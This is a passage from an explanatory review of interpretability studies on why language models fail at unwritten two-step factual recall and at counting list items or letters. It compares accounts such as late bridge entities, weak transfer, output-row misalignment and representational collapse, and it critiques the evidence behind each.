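Some factual questions depend on an intermediate result that the model never writes down, just as a middle digit of a product depends on a running sum. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to work out that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then recall that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity because he links the two facts. A model may get each fact right when asked about it separately and still get the combined question wrong.

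The model largely avoids this problem when it writes out its reasoning, because once it has written "John Lennon", it only has to answer a one-step question. Researchers who study this failure therefore make the model answer immediately.

The difficulty depends heavily on the kind of bridge. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, using questions chosen so that a model was unlikely to have seen the first name and the answer together in training. The best models combined the two facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

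### How a model can hop too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed the explanation that later studies refine or dispute. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. If a model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question for that model, since it could have reached the answer without identifying John Lennon as the performer. For each model, they compared the questions it answered correctly with 202 to 595 questions that it got wrong despite getting both steps right separately.

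To find out which entity a vector represented, they used a method called Patchscopes. It inserts the vector into a second prompt, which begins with descriptions such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and lets the model continue. If the vector represents Lennon, the model should name and describe him. On correctly answered questions, the results suggested three stages:

1. In the early layers, the vector at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
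2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is".
3. In the later layers, the vector at "is" comes to represent Yoko Ono.

A model can't return to an earlier layer while processing a single token. If Lennon's name reaches the last token at layer 20, only the layers after that can look up his spouse. Those layers may not store the fact, even if earlier layers would have found it if the question had named Lennon. The small models that accepted 5 + 8 = 16 seem to have had a similar problem, because they computed the correct total too late to check it.

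The evidence that the bridge appears late in failed runs is mixed. In Llama-3-8B, the bridge first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. But the delay was only 0.2 layers in Llama-2-7B, and in Llama-2-13B and Pythia-6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier on failed questions. These averages exclude the 22% to 59% of questions in each set on which Patchscopes never found the bridge.

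The final answer was also readable at the last token in 33–65% of failed cases. In some of these, the model may have completed both steps and then failed to output the result. Patchscopes could overstate how often this happens, though, because it passes the token's vector through additional layers that might complete an unfinished second step.

### Back-patching

If the second step fails because it starts too late, moving the vector to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching:

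1. Run the question and save the vector at one token after a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same question again and insert the saved vector at the same token in an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
3. Let the model continue from there and check its answer.

The layers in between then process the vector a second time, without any new parameters or training. The table gives the share of failed questions for which at least one pair of layers produced the right answer:

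| Model | Vector at the end of the first step ("Imagine") | Vector at the last token ("is") |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia-12B | 63.2% | 61.8% |

These figures are upper bounds, because picking the successful pair requires knowing the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the source is later than the target. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Real attempts aren't independent, and a random change is unlikely to produce "Yoko Ono", so this calculation doesn't show that the successes are due to chance. Repeating the search with vectors from unrelated questions would show how many successes come from trying so many pairs.

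Back-patching also kept 100% of the correct answers, but this is weak evidence that the method is harmless, because an answer counted as kept if just one pair of layers left it unchanged. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to run a model, and they expect written reasoning to work far better.

Even if back-patching genuinely corrects an answer, late computation may not have caused the original error. In Llama-2-13B, back-patching at the last token worked best with vectors from the upper layers, where the answer is often already readable. The inserted vector may therefore strengthen a partly formed answer instead of giving the model more layers to compute one.

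### Weak signals and missing transfer

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, used the same questions to look for more than one kind of failure. Suppose a model can name Russia as Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship and Moscow as Russia's capital, but can't name the capital of the country Dostoyevsky was a citizen of. The researchers call this failure inconsistent if the model names Moscow when another question leads to Russia through a different person, and incorrect if the model fails however the question leads to Russia.

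They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge and the final answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Model and information | Correct answers | Fails in some contexts | Fails in all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3: bridge at the end of the first step | 63.1% | 75.2% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3: bridge at the last token | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3: answer at the last token | 56.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
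| Qwen2.5: bridge at the end of the first step | 71.2% | 74.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5: bridge at the last token | 52.9% | 63.7% | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5: answer at the last token | 71.2% | 39.4% | 25.2% |

When a model failed in only some contexts, the bridge usually reached the last token, but the answer often didn't appear there. Yao and colleagues suggest that the bridge signal is too weak to start the second step. Late arrival of the bridge is a poor explanation for these failures in Llama-3, because the bridge first became readable at the last token at layer 9.8 on average, compared with layer 13.2 when the model answered correctly.

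When a model failed in all contexts, the bridge rarely reached the last token. When it did in Llama-3, it arrived at layer 21.1 on average, which fits the original account. The researchers attribute most of these failures to missing transfer, where the model finds the bridge but doesn't move it to where the second step takes place.

They tested the distinction with two kinds of patch. Back-patching worked better on questions that failed in only some contexts, while copying the vector from the end of the first step to the last token usually worked better on questions that failed in all contexts. This pattern supports the diagnosis better than a single overall success rate would, because the diagnosis predicts which patch should help each group.

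The measurements don't establish that the bridge signal is weak, though. Patchscopes tests whether a model can name the bridge from a vector, not how strong the signal is, and back-patching changes the layer as well as the vector. Scaling up the bridge signal at its original layer would be a more direct test.

Missing transfer may not fully explain the failures in the other group either. In Llama-3, the second relation, such as "capital of", was readable at the last token in 66.9% of correct cases but only 28.1% of cases that failed in all contexts. Even with Russia available, a model that had lost the relation would still fail.

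### Answers that appear before the bridge

All these explanations assume that the model finds the bridge before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B with questions of two to four steps, and looked for cases where the final answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge.

On four-step questions in Llama-3-8B, the answer first appeared at the last token at layer 4.24 on average, and the first bridge appeared at the subject's name at layer 5.61. Among questions on which both were readable, the answer came first in 69.8% of four-step questions, 46.0% of three-step questions and 37.2% of two-step questions. Liu and colleagues' finding that the answer does not precede the bridge in two-step questions is true only of the averages.

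In the earlier study, on questions that Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token before the bridge became readable there, on average. This doesn't contradict the proposed order, because the bridge had already appeared at the end of the first step. But it does suggest that the last token need not represent the bridge clearly before the answer emerges.

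Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once, and that attention in later layers extracts the relevant one. A model can reach the answer through the bridge or directly from the wording of the question. For a two-step question, leaving out other routes, they write its probability roughly as:

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise route) × P(bridge) × P(answer, given bridge) + P(direct route) × P(answer, given direct route)

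A model might fail to answer a question because its early layers don't recall enough about the answer, or because its later layers don't extract it. Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works by putting information about the answer into the early layers, where recall was too weak. They offer this as a reinterpretation and don't run new back-patching experiments to test it.

Their evidence for inversion has two weaknesses. First, Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, where the model may name a common country by chance. Such accidents matter more because the researchers looked for the first layer at which a name appears. After they filtered out descriptions that had little to do with the question, the four-step inversion in Llama-3-8B remained but was small. The answer appeared 0.17 layers earlier with one filter and 0.78 layers earlier with the other. In GPT-J, the first bridge still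 appeared before the answer on average.

The second is that a readable answer may have no influence on the model's output. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced individual vectors in a normal run with vectors from a run with noise added to the subject's name. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer vectors at the last tokens lowered the right answer's probability more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama-3-8B, replacements at the last tokens had a much smaller effect. Llama-3-8B, which shows the clearest inversion, therefore seems to rely less on these early signals.

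### What would separate the accounts

The accounts differ in what they say should repair a failed question:

| Account | What goes wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping too late | The bridge appears after the layers that could use it | Supplying the bridge early, but not late |
| Weak signal | The bridge arrives in time but has too little effect | Strengthening it at the same layer |
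| Missing transfer | The bridge doesn't reach the last token | Copying it there |
| Poor recall | The early layers don't bring up the answer | Strengthening the answer there, even without the bridge |

Back-patching can't distinguish them because it may change the timing, strength and content of the signal at once. A better experiment would insert a clean representation of the bridge, with nothing about the second step, and vary only the layer.

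Shi (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. For the "Imagine" question, this would mean taking the vector for Lennon from the neutral sentence "This is about John Lennon" and inserting it at the end of "the performer of Imagine". Inserting the vector in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 6% to about 20%, and the benefit faded in later layers. Naming the bridge (Lennon, in this example) in the question gave 34%. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, insertion worked best in a similar range of early layers. Accuracy was low partly because the test included questions whose second fact the model didn't know.

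This is the best evidence that timing can matter, because the same entity helps at one depth and not at another. It doesn't show that the bridge appears late in ordinary failures. Qwen2.5-7B also seems to need the bridge early and to keep using it through most of the remaining layers. Blocking attention to it from layer 22 onwards made 14% of correct answers wrong, while blocking it from layer 24 onwards did so for only 1%.

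In a separate test on 213 questions, Shi replaced the bridge's vector with the clean version at a layer inside the window. Accuracy rose from 51% to 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 43% to 57% in Llama-3-8B and from 45% to 58% in Qwen3-8B. A poor representation of the bridge therefore explains some of the errors. But the models still got 32–43% of the questions wrong, and they lacked only 9–14% of the second facts, so many errors must have another cause.

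The gains don't completely rule out the recall account. A vector for John Lennon may already carry information about Yoko Ono, because early layers often add facts about a person to the vector at that person's name. One test would be to remove the information about Ono from the vector while keeping Lennon's identity. If the repair still worked, the model would have to be using the bridge to find the answer.

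Another possibility is that the bridge signal is too strong. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which errors often occurred because the bridge's logit was higher than the answer's. This account has the advantage of predicting a particular wrong answer, "John Lennon". Shi found that models trained on a changed fact named the new bridge in 25% to 56% of their errors. But that training had taught the models to output the bridge's name, so the figure may be lower for facts they already knew.

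### Two repairs based on these accounts

Yao and colleagues used their diagnosis to design training examples that make a model use a new fact in several kinds of reasoning. After training on these examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 57.3% on a benchmark of questions about changed facts, compared with 27.6% after a standard method of fine-tuning. But many such questions ask for the new fact itself as the final answer. On questions where the new fact supplied only the bridge, Shi found that training on these examples gave 27–34% accuracy across three models, while plain fine-tuning gave 30%.

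Shi's own repair trains the model's vector at a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine" to match its vector for "John Lennon". When applied to facts that Qwen2.5-7B had already learned, the repair raised accuracy from 75% to 89% on two-step questions whose second step and wording weren't in the training. Fine-tuning on the same facts without matching the vectors lowered accuracy to 57%. Performance on other facts fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

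This repair added no new facts, so it is good evidence that the way the model represents the bridge causes some failures. It doesn't show whether the representation forms too late, is too weak, or differs from what the second step can use.

### Second steps that training never practised

Researchers rarely know which facts a pretrained model's training text has already combined. To control this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, each linking two of 2,000 entities by a relation. The models learned every fact separately, but the two-step questions in their training used only 95% of the facts.

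The results depended on which fact came second:

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Model with repeated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the successes to how the model represents the bridge. They replaced the bridge's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, so the model represented the same entity differently in different contexts. As the replacements began to leave the answer correct, accuracy on new two-step questions rose too. Vectors from practised facts became interchangeable before those from unpractised facts, which matches the order in which the first two rows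 of the table improved.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures in the last two rows to the upper layers. Inconsistent representations don't explain these failures, because the lower layers produced a usable bridge in these cases too. When the model answers a one-step question, the lower layers have already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. In a two-step question, the upper layers receive the bridge and must look up the second fact. They learn to do this only for facts that serve as second steps in training.

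To check this, the researchers measured how well a linear formula could predict the final vector from the one at layer 5. It worked almost perfectly for one-step questions and much less well for two-step questions, as expected if only two-step questions require a lookup in the upper layers. In a more convincing experiment, they trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presenting each entity and relation as internal vectors instead of tokens. This greatly improved accuracy on the failed types of question, although the training included no new two-step questions.

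The models with repeated layers run the same four layers twice, so they have the usual depth but half as many separate layers. Facts that the lower layers can look up are therefore available again for the second step. On questions in ordinary language, two such models got 62–79% right when the second fact was unpractised. However, *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a similar model remained far from perfect, which it attributes to a mismatch between the vectors leaving the first pass and the input the layers are suited to.

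These experiments support part of the original account, since the later layers do lack facts that the earlier ones can use. But they also show that the model can fail to answer a question even when it identifies the bridge entity no later than usual. It can identify the bridge entity at the same layer in two questions and answer only the one whose second fact its later layers have learned to look up.

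Such gaps could help explain a result in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). Models including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one fact was real. Pretraining may have given the models practice in using the real facts, although the invented-world experiments can't confirm this for models of that size.

### Newer models without written reasoning

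Models seem to learn this skill slowly during ordinary pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), two-step recall without written reasoning began to appear only in the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on 1 trillion tokens of text, even though one-step recall was nearly perfect.

Frontier models have improved considerably. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. For the last two figures, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this aid, Opus 4 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%.

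The bridge's late appearance alone doesn't readily explain why the extra numbers help. They add token positions but no layers, so a bridge that appears at layer 40 still can't be used at layer 10. The added positions may instead give the model more chances to recall the bridge early enough, or more places to copy it from.

From an informal test of 24 prompts, Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, estimates that GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can handle about four or five steps without written reasoning, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. For one question, a model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question identified Belgrade only through a chain that began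 with Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20% and Sol's to zero.

Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from repeated layers, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts stored early in the network. The experiments with invented facts make this plausible, but Astra and Sol may differ in many other ways. Testing the idea would require comparing models that differ only in whether their layers repeat.

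## Counting items in a list

When a model miscounts the items in a list, researchers can often still read the correct count from its internal activations. This makes counting errors seem stranger than failures on two-step questions, where the intermediate result may never have reached the layers that use it.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 10, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Yet linear probes at the last token of the prompt predicted the number of apples almost perfectly. In Llama-3.2-1B, they explained more than 99% of the variation in that number from the first layer onwards.

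Three other studies from 2026 found similar gaps, but the four studies disagree about what keeps the model from turning the count into a correct answer. They also differ in how well they rule out the possibility that the probes read something other than a count.

### An MLP layer that writes 8

Venkatesh proposes that a late MLP layer overwrites the right count with a fixed number. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed 12 as the top-ranked number both before layer 14 and after that layer's attention heads. After the layer's MLP, the top number was 8, and it stayed 8 through the final layer. The right answer, 10, remained among the five highest-ranked tokens.

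To test whether this MLP causes the error, Venkatesh set its output to zero for lists of different lengths:

| Apples in the list | Top number before the MLP | Normal answer | Answer without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

These results don't support the claim that the MLP overwrites a correct count. The number it replaces is 12 for every list in the table, which is correct only when the list has 12 apples. Removing the MLP never corrected a wrong answer, and it made the only correct answer wrong. For the original list of ten apples, the answer stayed at 8, perhaps because another component also writes 8 or because later layers compensate for the missing output. The trace shows where 8 becomes the leading answer, but not that this MLP keeps the model from answering 10.

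The evidence is better for Llama-3.2-3B, where the logit lens ranked 10 first before the MLP in layer 26 and 14 first after it. Venkatesh replaced this MLP's output with its average output on lists of ten different words. The model then answered correctly for 9 and 11 apples, and one too high for 10 and 12. The replacement might itself have pushed the answers towards numbers near 10, but they rose with the length of the list, so the rest of the network must have supplied some information about that length.

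This MLP's effect also depended on the format. With spaces between the apples, it favoured 14 over 10 by 1.75 logits. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it favoured 10 by between 2.1 and 4.1 logits, and the model answered correctly. The MLP therefore responds to something about an unbroken run of words, much as certain late layers in Qwen-2.5-72B pushed towards minus signs. It is only part of the cause, because when the question began with "how many", the MLP still favoured 14 by 1.06 logits but the model answered 10.

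The pattern doesn't hold consistently in the other models. Llama-3.2-1B still answered 8 when commas separated the items. Venkatesh reports in one place that commas correct Qwen2.5-1.5B's answer and in another that no separator does. Llama-3.2-1B counted correctly when the repeated item was "1" or "0" instead of a word, but answered 9 when it was "7".

### Count or length

The probes in this study were trained on 13 prompts that differed only in the number of apples, from 3 to 15. Each extra apple therefore made the prompt one token longer, so a probe that measured only prompt length would score as well as one that measured the number of apples.

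Venkatesh tested each prompt with a probe trained on the other 12, which guards against simple memorisation. But the probe may still be reading the prompt's length rather than the number of apples, because a probe trained on lists of 8 and 10 apples can place a list of 9 between them by length alone. This matters for the proposed explanation because a model that represents only prompt length would still have to work out how many of the tokens are apples, and could fail at that step.

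If one apple in a list of ten is replaced with a banana, the list still has ten items but only nine apples. If a probe trained on all-apple lists predicted 10 for this list, it would be detecting the list's length rather than the number of apples. Venkatesh gave five models such a list, and all of them answered incorrectly. Qwen2.5-3B, which had counted ten apples correctly, answered 10 again, so it may have been reporting the list's length both times. But Qwen2.5-7B answered 8, which matches neither the number of apples nor the length.

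### A count in the wrong direction

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, used prompts that avoid much of this problem. Each prompt contained a passage about animals and asked how many of one kind, such as cats, it mentioned. The length of the passage, the spacing and the number of other animals varied independently of the count. In Qwen3-8B, rounding the output of a probe at the last token gave the right count 98.7% of the time, but the model itself was right only 13.7% of the time when its answer was restricted to the digits 1 to 9.

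Garcia attributes the gap to the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit of "5" is the product of its row and the final vector h:

logit(5) = row(5) · h

If one more cat moves h a distance s in some direction, the logit changes by:

change = s × length of row(5) × cosine of the angle between the row and that direction

A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means that they are at right angles. The highest average cosine Garcia found at any layer between the probe's direction and the rows for number tokens was 0.032. The rows for digits in Qwen3-8B have an average length of about 1.46, so at that cosine, a step of length 1 along the probe's direction would change a digit's logit by only about 0.05. The count would therefore have little direct effect on which digit gets the highest logit.

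However, almost any two directions in a space this large are nearly orthogonal. The typical cosine between random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or 0.016, for Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions. Garcia also measured an average of 0.016, so the count direction is no better aligned with the digit rows than a random direction would be. That isn't a fault in itself, because most of what a model represents shouldn't directly raise a digit's score, and a later layer can convert a count into a signal that does.

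Garcia answers that some information is better aligned with the output rows. A probe for the model's next token had a cosine of 0.115 with them. But the next token is the one thing the final vector must express directly, so it sets a high standard for a count stored in the early layers.

Three of Garcia's own results suggest that the cosine doesn't explain the errors:

- When the questions used more natural wording and a chat format, Qwen3-8B got 88.7% right, with a cosine of 0.015.
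- After training the digit rows on counting problems had raised accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%, their cosine with the count direction was still only 0.028.
- When Garcia defined the count direction by the difference between average vectors for different counts, the cosine was 0.038, about three times the average for random directions.

The last result matters because a probe's direction is whatever helps it predict the count, which can differ from the direction in which the vectors move as the count rises. Alignment with each row separately is also an indirect measure, because the choice between "5" and "4" depends on the difference between their rows, and the digit rows are similar (average cosine 0.735).

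### Retraining nine rows or the attention layers

To test the diagnosis, Garcia retrained only the output rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 numbers. In another version, small trainable additions changed the attention heads' queries and values, using 7.67 million numbers. The table gives accuracy on the animal passages, except that the last figure also includes letter counting and addition:

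| Part of Qwen3-8B retrained | Only digits allowed | Any next token allowed | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Nine digit rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention queries and values | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The nine-row result shows that the final vector contains useful information about the count, but not that the original rows caused the errors. Retraining those rows is much like training a new linear probe and using it as the output, so it would allow some improvement whenever the count can be decoded linearly, whatever had prevented the model from using it.

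The retrained model scored 0% in free generation because it tended to begin with words such as "Let's see", which the new digit rows couldn't prevent, and ran out of tokens before giving a number. When Garcia forced it to write a digit, accuracy returned to 59.2%. The 60.3% in the same row of the table comes from separate training, designed to make the right digit outscore words and punctuation as well as other digits. The 0% and the 60.3% can't describe the same model in the same conditions, because a model that ranks the right digit first on 60.3% of prompts would also start its answer with that digit when generating freely from those prompts.

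The remaining errors are also hard to explain by Garcia's suggestion that words and punctuation outscore the larger digits, because the test allowed only digits as answers. With the retrained rows, the model was right on 92–100% of passages with one or two animals, 31–51% of those with four to seven, and 72% of those with nine. A simpler possibility is that the middle counts are harder to separate with one row each, because a middle digit has to outscore both smaller and larger digits.

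Retraining attention worked much better, and training on animal passages alone raised accuracy in free generation to 94.5–97%. Garcia concludes that the model needed better routing of the count to the output. But in a smaller comparison, with a single run of each version, retraining only the MLP layers gave 96% accuracy in free generation, while retraining the queries and values gave 63.5%. This weakens Garcia's conclusion, because training can apparently build the missing step in several parts of the network.

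### Letter counts that fade on the way

The probes at the last token suggest that Qwen3-8B carries the count of animals to the position where it must answer. Letter counting seems to be different. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families questions such as how many times "p" appears in "apple". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered 1, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers about evenly across the three.

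The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words that weren't in its training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes for the count within a single token were more than 90% accurate in the early layers. Accuracy was above 80% at the last token of the word, but below 80% at every layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Longer words tend to contain more of any letter, so word length may have helped the probes, but it probably doesn't explain all of their accuracy.

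This loss of information is a possible explanation for the errors. If the model can't retrieve a reliable count from the word, answering 1 is a reasonable fallback, because a letter that appears in an English word usually appears only once. Datta and colleagues put more weight on a different explanation. They argue that the last layers suppress the right answer, and they measure this under the logit lens as:

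gap = probability of the model's answer − probability of the right answer

In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the final layer's attention heads and 8 at the final MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP accounted for almost all the suppression, at about 7.5 points.

A widening gap is weak evidence of suppression, though. Suppose one layer raises the probability of the wrong answer from 5% to 40% and that of the right answer from 4% to 25%. The gap grows from 1 to 15 points, although the right answer has become more likely. The researchers also measured the gap only on errors, where the wrong answer must end up more likely than the right one. Since the logit lens gives digits little probability until the late layers, the gap would open late whatever caused the error.

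Activation patching gives more direct support for one component. Datta and colleagues changed the word or the letter in a prompt, then restored the output of one of Qwen2.5-3B's last attention heads from the original run. Performance fell by 10–15% of the difference between the runs. No head consistently carried the count from the word to the end of the prompt. These results therefore fit weak transfer spread over many heads at least as well as they fit active suppression.

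Datta and colleagues found the same patterns in models with up to 9 billion parameters and concluded that neither scale nor further training solves the problem. This conclusion holds only within the range they tested. GPT-6 Astra counted the letters of a surname correctly every time in one of Subramani's multi-step questions.

### Different wrong numbers on the same lists

If one mechanism caused all counting errors, different models should make similar mistakes. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, checked this by giving seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The models had to say how many items were inside the brackets:

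| Model | Common words: correct | Random strings: correct | Usual errors on common words | Probe correct when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | Nearby even number | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | Nearby even number | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | Too high | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | Even number, mostly too low | 93% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38% | 46% | Even number, too low | 90% |
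| OLMo-2-32B | 30% | 45% | A few middling numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | Too low | 96% |

Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of 11, for which it usually answered 12. It got 75% of the lists of 12 right and none of the lists of 15, for which it tended to answer 14. A gradual increase in difficulty with length can't explain this pattern. A model's family doesn't explain it either, since the smaller Gemma-2-9B did worse on even lengths than on odd ones.

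The tendency to answer with even numbers seems to start before instruction tuning. In lists of 10 to 15 common words, the untuned version of Qwen2.5-32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate on even lengths than on odd ones. Instruction tuning widened the gap to 77 points. Ait Hou and colleagues searched OLMo's training data for possible causes, such as how often each number appeared, but didn't find one.

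Their probes learned from 520 lists, many more than Venkatesh used, but the same doubt applies. The instruction never changed, and each common word in the example lists was a single token for Qwen, so the prompt grew longer as the count rose. A probe trained on lists of up to 10 items also predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15, so it hadn't learned a general scale of quantity.

Another control shows how much a probe's findings can differ from what a model uses. Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes to predict the number the model would state. When the model's answer was wrong, these probes predicted it only 40–76% of the time, even though the last-layer vector they read determines at least the first token of that number. Probes of this kind thus read the true count more easily than the answer the model was about to give.

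When Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-2-32B had to list the items before giving a total, their accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%, which suggests that they have what they need to count. However, listing the items changes the task because the model can keep track as it goes, so the result doesn't establish that the total was already available when the model answered directly.

### A late-layer fix that doesn't transfer

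Qwen and Gemma both tended to replace odd numbers with even ones, so Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether the same repair would work in both. They multiplied the output of one late MLP layer by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves its size. They picked the layer that worked best on half of the errors and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits.

The repair fixed 20% of the odd-length errors in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B. An earlier trial on eight errors had suggested about 69% for Gemma, which shows how misleading it can be to choose a layer and test it on the same few cases. The repair also fixed 28% of the errors in Mistral-Small-24B, which makes similar mistakes, although the researchers had predicted it would barely help. Similar wrong answers therefore don't imply a similar cause, and nobody can yet predict where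 this repair will work.

Even in Qwen, reversing the MLP's output corrected 84 answers but broke 182. When the researchers instead adjusted the strength of a late MLP, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.5% on lists of even length but fell from 65.3% to 58.1% on lists of odd length. If the MLP were simply overwriting a correct count, weakening it should have restored that count for both even and odd lengths. The MLP seems instead to shift the balance between neighbouring numbers.

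A more targeted change also caused errors on lists the model had counted correctly. The researchers added the average vector for the true count and subtracted the average vector for the model's answer. This fixed up to 33% of the errors in Qwen2.5-32B, 43% in Qwen2.5-14B and 28% in Gemma. But on lists that Gemma had counted correctly, it reduced accuracy from 100% to 35%.

These results weaken Venkatesh's account more than the general idea that late layers can mislead a model. Late MLPs influence the stated number in several models, but none of the interventions reveals a correct count that the model would have stated without interference from one component.

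### Tokens that hide the letters

A common explanation for letter-counting errors is tokenization. A model may receive "strawberry" as one or a few tokens rather than as individual letters, so to count the letters it must have learned from its training text how each token is spelled. This makes letter counting harder for a model than for a person, who can look at the word.

Tokenization can explain only part of why models fail to count letters. It can explain why a model needs extra knowledge for this task, and why that knowledge might be patchy for rare tokens. But the probes that Datta and colleagues trained could usually recover a letter's count from a single token, including tokens not used in training, so the models had learned a good deal about spelling. Their answers were still close to chance accuracy.

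Tokenization explains even less about errors in counting lists of words. Every apple in Venkatesh's list was one token, so the model had ten separate tokens to count. Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether splitting items into more tokens makes counting harder, using lists of random strings such as "7nyh5", which took about four times as many tokens per item as common words. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, by between 7 and 24 percentage points.

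Random strings are also less alike than common words, which may make the items easier to tell apart, so the test doesn't show that splitting items into more tokens is harmless. The extra tokens might even help, as the spaces between digits did in multiplication.

The researchers also checked whether Qwen2.5-32B was counting pieces of text separated by spaces. They included one two-word item, such as "new york", so that there was one more piece than there were items. When the number of items was even, the model gave that number 65–78% of the time and the number of pieces at most 12.5% of the time. The lists of 11 items are less informative than the paper suggests. The model answered 12 for 85% of them, but 12 is both the number of pieces and the model's usual wrong answer for 11 ordinary words.

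### Why long runs of one token merge

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) give a different explanation, based on the input, in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a transformer must eventually confuse a long run of a repeated token with a run one token longer. They call this representational collapse.

The reason is that attention computes an average. Suppose the last token attends equally to one starting token with the value 0 and n apples with the value 1. The head's output is:

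output = n / (n + 1)

Adding one more apple changes it by:

difference = 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

Going from 10 apples to 11 changes the output by 0.0076, but going from 50 to 51 changes it by only 0.0004. Models often store numbers in a format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. The outputs for 50 and 51 apples would round to the same number.

The proof extends this to a full transformer in four steps:

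1. The two sequences are identical except that the last token appears once more in the longer one. The vectors at their final positions therefore start out the same.
2. Attention scores have an upper and a lower limit, so as the sequence grows, the weight on any single token shrinks towards zero. The extra token then makes almost no difference to the average.
3. The weights on all the other tokens also become nearly the same in both sequences, provided that the effect of position on attention fades to zero with distance.
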